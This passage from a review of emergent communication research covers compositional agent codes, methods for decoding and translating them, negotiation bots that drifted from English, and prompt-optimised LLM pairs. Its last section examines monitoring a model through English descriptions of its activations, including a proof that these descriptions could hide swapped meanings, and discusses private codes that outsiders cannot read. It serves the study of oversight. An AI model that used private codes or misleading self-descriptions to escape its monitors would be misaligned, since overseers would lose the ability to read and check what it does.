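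The researchers tested the agents on combinations that had not come up in training. They also paired every symbol with one concept in the way that produced the most matches, then computed the share of symbols that matched. The last two columns give this share:

| Objects | Accuracy from scratch | After the first step only | After both steps | Match from scratch | Match after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
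| Attribute lists | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

In the first three rows, agents that had only named single properties could already combine the names. On the attribute lists, their messages scored 0.98 for bag-of-symbols disentanglement but only 0.05 for positional disentanglement, because the order of the symbols carried no meaning.

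The speaker had to see more than one object to develop compositional messages. On the attribute lists, showing it one object instead of two hardly changed accuracy but lowered the compositionality scores almost to chance. A limited vocabulary was not enough to produce compositional messages. The agents in the "from scratch" columns had exactly as many symbols as concepts, but they still didn't give each concept its own symbol.

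The researchers also helped the agents a lot by choosing the concepts, grouping the objects accordingly, and setting the length of each message to the number of properties it had to express. So the method shows that networks can combine parts they have learned, but not that they would find those parts without that help. Results were weaker on photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts are less clear-cut.

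The QR codes held the same kind of information as the attribute lists, but no part of a QR code looks like "red" or "small". Agents trained from scratch identified new combinations 98% of the time, using symbols that rarely matched any property. They presumably described patterns of black and white squares. This clearly counts against the fourth premise, at least if "parts with stable meanings" means parts that people would name. Practice with single properties even made these agents slightly worse.

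### Roots and endings

Most of these experiments treat each symbol as a word. Human languages build words out of sounds or letters that have no meaning of their own, a feature linguists call double articulation. Gilberti and colleagues gave their agents only eight characters and messages of nine positions, so the agents had to use groups of characters for most meanings. In one version of their reconstruction game, the three attributes stood for a verb's root, tense and person, and had 42, 2 and 3 values respectively.

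The researchers looked for the groups using byte-pair encoding, a compression method that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into one. The method needs few units per message when a language strings its parts together, as in "play" plus "ed", and more when one part interrupts another, as in "sang", where the vowel marks the tense inside the root.

Without further pressure, the agents' codes ranged from one type to the other. The researchers then penalized two even-numbered or two odd-numbered characters in a row, as a crude stand-in for sound sequences that are hard to pronounce. The average number of units per message fell from 3.26 to 2.34 in the verb game, and from 3.82 to 3.53 in a game with three attributes of 16 values each.

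Gilberti and colleagues take this as evidence that ease of pronunciation favours stringing parts together, but they give a simpler explanation too. If even and odd characters must alternate, only 32 of the 64 possible pairs of neighbouring characters remain, so any such code is easier to compress, whatever its parts mean. The effect on topographic similarity was inconsistent. The score fell from 0.25 to 0.14 in the verb game, but rose from 0.09 to 0.24 when the agents had to express only a root and one attribute with six values. Spanish and Arabic verb forms scored higher than all the agents' codes except one, which reached 0.51.

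Human languages often fuse several grammatical meanings into one ending, as Spanish does with "-amos", which expresses the first person, the plural and the present tense. Languages rarely fuse a root with its grammar, as English does in "went". To look for fusion, Gilberti and colleagues treated two attributes as one and checked how this affected topographic similarity. In six of eight runs of the verb game, tense and person were the best pair to combine. If all three pairs were equally likely to be best, tense and person would come out best in at least six runs in about 2% of experiments.

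One reason the agents fused tense with person, but not with the root, may be the number of units they had to learn. Fusing two tenses with three persons takes six units instead of five, while fusing two tenses with 42 roots would take 84 instead of 44. The root may also have stayed separate because the researchers gave it 90% of the weight in the accuracy score during training. The fusion was weak, since combining the best pair left the average score almost unchanged.

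### Learning human text from agents' messages

In their large search for human-like messages, Boldt and Mortensen used a different test, which measures how much training a language model on the messages helps it predict human text. Messages from their best systems did better than Hindi and every earlier emergent language tested, but much worse than Mandarin, French and Arabic.

Beating Hindi means less than it seems, because the model had much less Hindi content to learn from. The test gives every language the same number of text units, but the method for dividing text into units used more than twice as many for Hindi as for French to express the same content.

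Scores had a moderate positive correlation with the entropy of the symbols, which measures how unpredictable they are (0.57), and with the agents' success at their game (0.40). High entropy seems to be necessary but not sufficient. When Boldt and Mortensen searched for high entropy directly, the resulting languages did well but not as well as the best ones.

The agents' word frequencies still differed from human ones. In human text, a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The agents used many symbols about equally often and almost never used the rest. This isn't surprising, because all the objects in their game were equally common.

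The finding that vocabularies of around 10,000 symbols work best need not conflict with the evidence for small vocabularies, because the two lines of research measure different things. After training, the agents with the larger vocabularies used only about 1,000 symbols. In the best system, the objects had 11 attributes with six values each, or 66 values in all, which still left about 15 symbols for every value. Such a language could contain many synonyms, or symbols whose meaning changes with the context. The test can't show whether it does, because the model discards what it has learned about individual symbols before it moves on to human text and keeps only what it has learned about how symbols follow one another. A language could therefore do well on this test even if no symbol had a meaning of its own.

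### Pressures that recur

Many of the methods for encouraging structure are supported by only one study, but a few have worked in several. Several groups found that listeners that must learn a code from scratch favour regular codes. Giving the two agents different views of an object also helped in at least three studies that Bailey and colleagues review, probably because the agents then have fewer accidental details to communicate.

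The idea behind *CtD* has precedents too. Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman found in 2021 that topographic similarity rose when speakers had to describe a set of objects with something in common, and rose further when the speaker and listener saw different examples. That year, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues trained one listener with two speakers, one naming colours and the other shapes. A new speaker paired with this listener then learned to express both, and the pair generalised better than agents that used the obverter method.

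Two other results appear to conflict. Shangmin Guo and colleagues found in 2020 that discrimination games produced higher topographic similarity than reconstruction games. Ben Zion and colleagues, however, proved that reconstruction should favour codes that reflect similarity between objects, and found that in practice it did so more strongly than discrimination. The results may be compatible, because Ben Zion and colleagues looked at which objects share a message, while topographic similarity mostly compares objects whose messages differ. A code can group similar objects under one message and still give neighbouring groups unrelated messages.

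In an experiment by Łukasz Kuciński and colleagues, a little noise in the channel made codes more compositional, but too much made them less so.

It is unclear how far these findings extend to larger systems. Bailey and colleagues estimate that most speakers in the studies they reviewed have fewer than 5.6 million weights. Of the 26 studies that used topographic similarity, only three applied it to pictures without a known list of properties. Chaabouni and colleagues warn that methods that improve compositionality in toy problems may not help in more realistic ones, and may even be a hindrance.

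## Whether people can read the protocol

Even if a protocol is perfectly regular, an onlooker can't tell from it what its parts mean. Training the agents to succeed at their task can't change that because, as in Lewis's games, the reward stays the same if both agents relabel their symbols in the same way. For example, if one swapped the weights for symbols 3 and 7 in the policy head of Chaabouni and colleagues' speaker and in both agents' embedding tables, the listener would pick the same photographs as before.

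The same is true of any other reordering of the symbols. With 20 symbols there are 20! orderings, or about 2.4 × 10^18, and all the resulting codes are equally good. The entropy bonus and the penalty on sudden changes don't favour any of them, because both depend only on the probabilities and not on which symbol has which probability. Each symbol's initial weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, so training is equally likely to produce any of these codes.

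If each symbol had one meaning, a person could translate the symbols with a dictionary of 20 entries. Symbols are harder to translate when they stand for something people have no word for, such as the comparisons some agents use to tell vectors of random noise apart. Researchers have tried to decode protocols after training and to tie them to a human language during training.

### Decoding a finished protocol

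The simplest way to decode a protocol is to look at which pictures get which messages. Havrylov and Titov tried this on a small sample of five-symbol messages. Messages that began with symbol 5747 went with pictures of animals, and those that began 5747, 5747, 7125 went with a particular type of bear. When 5747 was in the third position, the pictures had no obvious theme. The symbols seemed to narrow down the subject step by step, but this reading relies on the researchers recognising a theme in a few pictures.

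*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* presents an algorithm that does part of this work. It needs a list of each picture's properties, and has four steps:

1. Group the messages by the value of one property, such as the colour of the object.
2. In each group, find the positions where every message has the same symbol.
3. If several positions vary together, treat them as one pattern.
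4. Discard any position that has the same symbol in all groups.

ASRD would find the rule for colour in the swapped code from the previous section, because both messages for red objects start with "a" and both for blue objects start with "b". It would miss the rule for shape, because the messages for the two cups, "ac" and "bd", have no symbol in common.

The researchers tried ASRD on pictures of two shapes, such as a filled circle and a cross, in one of four spatial relationships. For speakers whose visual features were averaged over the picture, the symbols in seven of the ten message positions never changed. Symbol 10 in all three remaining positions meant that both shapes were filled but different. No pattern indicated the spatial relationship, as expected if averaging discards information about position. Depending on the visual features, ASRD found 6, 8 or 10 rules per speaker, but these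 agents chose the right picture only 24 to 36% of the time.

On photographs of people, animals and round objects, other agents were correct about 95% of the time, and ASRD found 12 to 25 rules per speaker. But for one of these speakers, each rule was a whole combination of eight symbols that stood for a single value, such as "skateboarding". These rules were closer to a list of memorised examples than to a grammar. ASRD therefore gave its clearest results for agents that communicated badly, although the two sets of pictures differ too much for a direct comparison.

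ASRD's rules also describe only what the speaker sends. The listener may ignore a regular pattern or respond to it differently than a person would. Kondylidis and colleagues observe that most studies don't check whether agents interpret symbols the same way, as long as the agents coordinate successfully.

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, translated whole messages into English without any examples of messages paired with their meanings. Their agents described photographs of everyday scenes using messages of six symbols, drawn from a vocabulary of 64. The researchers further trained a language model, already pretrained on English, on the agents' messages and a separate collection of captions. It learned partly by back-translation, in which the model translates a text into the other language and back, and is then adjusted so that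 the result is closer to the original.

They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. Each photograph had five human captions, and the best match counted. The listener chose from ten candidates:

| Distractors | Accuracy in the game | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Any photographs | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.21 |
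| Same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 |
| Same category, such as giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| None in particular (random messages) | 13.6% | 0.07 |

The translations often captured the main object or theme but not the finer details. The scores are low partly because translating without paired examples is hard. Levy and colleagues report a BLEU of only 5.65 for Chinese. But the random messages are a weak comparison, because captions share many stock phrases and a fluent caption of the wrong photograph would probably also score well above 0.07. A separate measure that compares each translation with the photograph gave a much smaller gap, with 0.18 to 0.19 for the agents' messages and 0.15 for random ones.

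The quality of a photograph's translation in one training run did not predict its quality in another. Levy and colleagues conclude that every run produces its own protocol, so a translator built for one pair of agents is of little use for another.

### Teaching the speaker some names

A code is easier for people to read if the agents use human words from the start. Lazaridou and colleagues had the informed speaker in their two-photograph game switch at random between playing the game and naming objects in labelled photographs. There were 100 labels and 100 symbols, and the speaker used the same layers to process the photographs in both tasks.

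With labels, the agents still won nearly every game. The speaker used 88 symbols, and purity, which measures how well symbols follow general categories, rose to 70%, from at most 46% without labels. When the target belonged to a labelled category, the speaker sent the matching symbol 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The labels therefore favoured one assignment of symbols to meanings over equivalent ones, which the reward alone can't do.

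In a second experiment, the speaker learned the same labels but played with objects and regions cut out of other photographs. The researchers then replaced the listener with people, showing each person two pictures and the word for the speaker's symbol and asking which picture the word fitted better. People's own descriptions of the pictures included any of the speaker's 100 words in only 8% of the 298 pairs, so the speaker usually had to stretch a word's meaning. All ten participants picked the right picture when it sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and eight of ten did when it sent "fence" for a patch of land.

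Overall, people chose correctly 68% of the time. Guessing between two pictures gives 50%, so 68% is what we would expect if people understood the word in 36% of cases and guessed in the rest. The researchers included only pairs where the neural listener chose correctly. The labels made the code partly readable to people, but the listener could still extract much more information from it.

### English sentences with other meanings

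Havrylov and Titov tried to make whole messages resemble English. They trained a language model on photo captions and penalised the speaker for sending messages to which the model gave low probability. The penalty is again the KL divergence, between the speaker's distribution over messages, q(m | picture), and the language model's, p(m).

Only q depends on the picture, so the language model p measures how likely a message is as English, not whether it is true of the picture. Suppose "a red bus" and "a blue bus" are equally likely captions. A speaker that swaps them gets the same penalty as one that uses them correctly, and the listener can learn the swapped meanings just as easily. The speaker could even describe pizzas with sentences about dogs if those sentences were about as common. The penalty rules out only relabellings that change the statistics of the messages enough to make them unlike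 English.

With the penalty, the listener chose the right photograph out of 128 only 52.5% of the time, down from 95.7% without it. A listener trained on people's captions also reached 52.5%, so the messages apparently carried about as much usable information as human captions do. The penalty also made the messages depend more on single words. Removing the most important word lowered the probability of the target by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.19 without the penalty and 0.29 for human captions. These results don't show that a person would have understood the messages.

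To tie words to their usual meanings, Havrylov and Titov also trained the speaker to reproduce human captions for a quarter of the photographs, so that calling a blue bus "a red bus" would be a mistake. The speaker's captions matched human ones about as well as those of a speaker trained only on captioning. They were also longer, averaging 13.9 words instead of 12.9, possibly because extra words help the listener identify the photograph.

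### Bots that drifted from English

In 2017, newspapers reported that two of Facebook's chatbots had invented their own language. The bots had first learned from English conversations, so they did not invent a protocol from scratch in Boldt and Mortensen's sense. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained recurrent networks on 5,808 negotiations between people. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each item was worth a different amount to each player.

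The networks first learned to imitate the human players, then practised against each other using REINFORCE, with the value of the items they obtained as the reward. When both networks kept learning, they drifted away from human language. This would be expected from the relabelling argument, because imitation starts the agents in English, but the later reward depends only on the deal, not on whether they still use English.

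Lewis and colleagues therefore let only one network learn by reward and kept the other as it was after imitation, because a private codeword gains nothing if the partner can't learn it. They also made one update from human dialogues after every four updates from reward. Some drift remained, and on new human dialogues the network's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. The researchers caution that this may partly reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

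Training by reward raised the agent's average score against the imitating network from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. A fixed partner can thus help keep an agent's words close to English while the agent still adapts to that partner's weaknesses.

### Agents that already know a language

More recent speakers and listeners often start as large pretrained models. In *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities*, Dutta and Dukkipati (2025) used a captioning model as the speaker. The listener read the caption with a language model and had to find the photograph among 1,250 candidates. The speaker's reward was the probability the listener gave to the correct photograph.

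This speaker kept using English during the game, and its captions became slightly more like human ones. Its BLEU score, computed on sequences of up to four words, rose from 27.8 to 29.0, although the agents received no new captions. One likely reason is that the listener's language model had already learned English, so accurate English was the easiest code for the pair to use.

Dutta and Dukkipati also built a smaller speaker by connecting a visual network to GPT-2, an early language model. It scored 16.3, compared with at most 6.5 for earlier methods that learn captioning without paired captions. The comparison favours the new method because this speaker was first trained on 8,000 captioned photographs from another collection.

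Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, changed their agents' instructions and left the weights fixed. The speaker was GLM-5 and the listener was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from a different company. The speaker saw a string of four letters, such as "zjvx", and described it in 12 symbols, each g or m. The listener had to pick the string out of eight. A third model read each agent's recent rounds and rewrote that agent's instructions without seeing the other agent's, and the two agents shared only the message and the reward.

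With rewritten instructions, the pair was right 90.6% of the time on strings that had not come up before, even without a record of earlier rounds. Guessing would give 12.5%. A cleverer listener could reach 58.9% without knowing the code, by noticing that a repeated block of symbols suggests a repeated letter. In the code the agents settled on, each letter had a block of three symbols:

| z | j | v | x |
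|---|---|---|---|
| ggm | mgm | gmm | mmm |

The assignment of blocks to letters is as arbitrary as in any other protocol, but both agents' instructions stated it in plain text, so a person could look it up. The code is readable because of where the agents store it, not because of the reward.

Written instructions don't always match what an agent does. In a harder game, objects had three letters with six possible values each, and messages had only eight binary symbols. Encoding each letter separately would take nine symbols, but the agents could treat the letters as digits of a base-six number and send that number in binary. For example, if k, b and q stand for 3, 5 and 4, then "kbq" is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110. One set of instructions for the speaker described this method in full, but the speakers' messages at this stage followed such a rule for at most 75% of objects.

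The best pair's accuracy in this game was only 11.2%, compared with 5% for random guessing. When Anand and colleagues gave the listener the speaker's rule, accuracy reached 96.8%, so the listener could use the code but had not discovered it. Some later runs succeeded after the researchers penalised the speaker for reusing messages, kept successful rounds in the listener's record for longer, and optimised the speaker first.

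Starting from a human language doesn't guarantee a readable protocol. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) found that vision-language models can be led to communicate in ways that outsiders find hard to interpret.

### English descriptions of a model's activity

The English descriptions of a language model's internal activity that Denamganaï tested are meant to let people monitor the model, so it matters in practice whether people can read them. A natural language autoencoder produces the descriptions through a reconstruction game. Its speaker describes an activation, the numbers the model computes internally, and its listener rebuilds the activation from that description. Both are modified copies of the monitored model, and they are scored on how closely the direction of the rebuilt activation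 matches that of the original.

Denamganaï proved that no such score can certify that a person will understand the texts correctly. Let V be the speaker, R the listener, and σ any rule that replaces every text with another and can be undone. Apply σ to everything the speaker writes, and have the listener undo it before reading. The new pair then rebuilds the activation as follows:

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

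The two changes cancel, so every reconstruction score stays the same. But a person who reads the new texts at face value gets different information. If σ swaps "the user asks about trademarks" with "the user asks about copyright", the person will think a trademark question is about copyright, and vice versa. This is the relabelling argument applied to whole English texts instead of symbols.

The proof shows that a high score can't guarantee readability, but it doesn't show what training produces. These speakers first learn from explanations in ordinary English, which makes a wholesale exchange of meanings unlikely, and Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and readability could still go together. But in one experiment Denamganaï cites, a system that had started with implausible explanations rebuilt activations almost as well as a standard one, explaining 68% of their variance instead of 70%.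 A language model judged only 0.7% of the first system's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard system.

To measure readability directly, Denamganaï used the ranking test described earlier, on conversations with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. A reader's score was the share of false accounts it ranked below the true one. Some accounts look false even without evidence, so Denamganaï also measured a floor, the score when the reader received a text about a different conversation:

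gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For example, a score of 0.615 with a floor of 0.563 is a gain of 12%.

For Qwen, the gains of 58 to 74% mentioned earlier mean that most readers could identify the conversation fairly well. The gains were much smaller when the false accounts changed only one or two claims in the true one:

| Reader and evidence | True account as first written | True account reworded |
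|---|---|---|
| Language model, reading the description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The system's own listener, reading the description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Listener from Gemma's system, reading the description | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Language model, reading the conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |

The two listeners' gains were no longer statistically significant after the true account was reworded, so the listeners had probably responded more to its wording than to its claims. For Gemma, the language model gained about 25% from the descriptions, still far less than it gained from the conversation itself.

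Both systems failed to separate true accounts from close false ones. The likelier explanation is that the descriptions lack the necessary details, because training never requires them to rule out a similar but false account. A private code between speaker and listener is a less likely explanation. If there were one, a system's own listener should understand the descriptions better than a listener from another system. Qwen's listener did not. Gemma's own listener had a 12-point advantage with the original wording but did 18 points worse after rewording. Private conventions may therefore make some descriptions harder for outsiders to read, but they don't explain the failure in both systems.

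All these accounts are about the conversation, which a person could read instead. Descriptions of activations would be more valuable if they revealed something the conversation doesn't. Denamganaï tested whether they do by giving the model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and also running it without the hint to see whether the hint had changed its answer.

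A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether a hint had changed the model's answer. Given one case where it had and one where it hadn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 72 to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87% for Gemma, with 50% expected by chance. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and readers of the descriptions gained at most 8%. Denamganaï took each description at a single point, just before the model gave its answer, so descriptions from other points might mention the hint.
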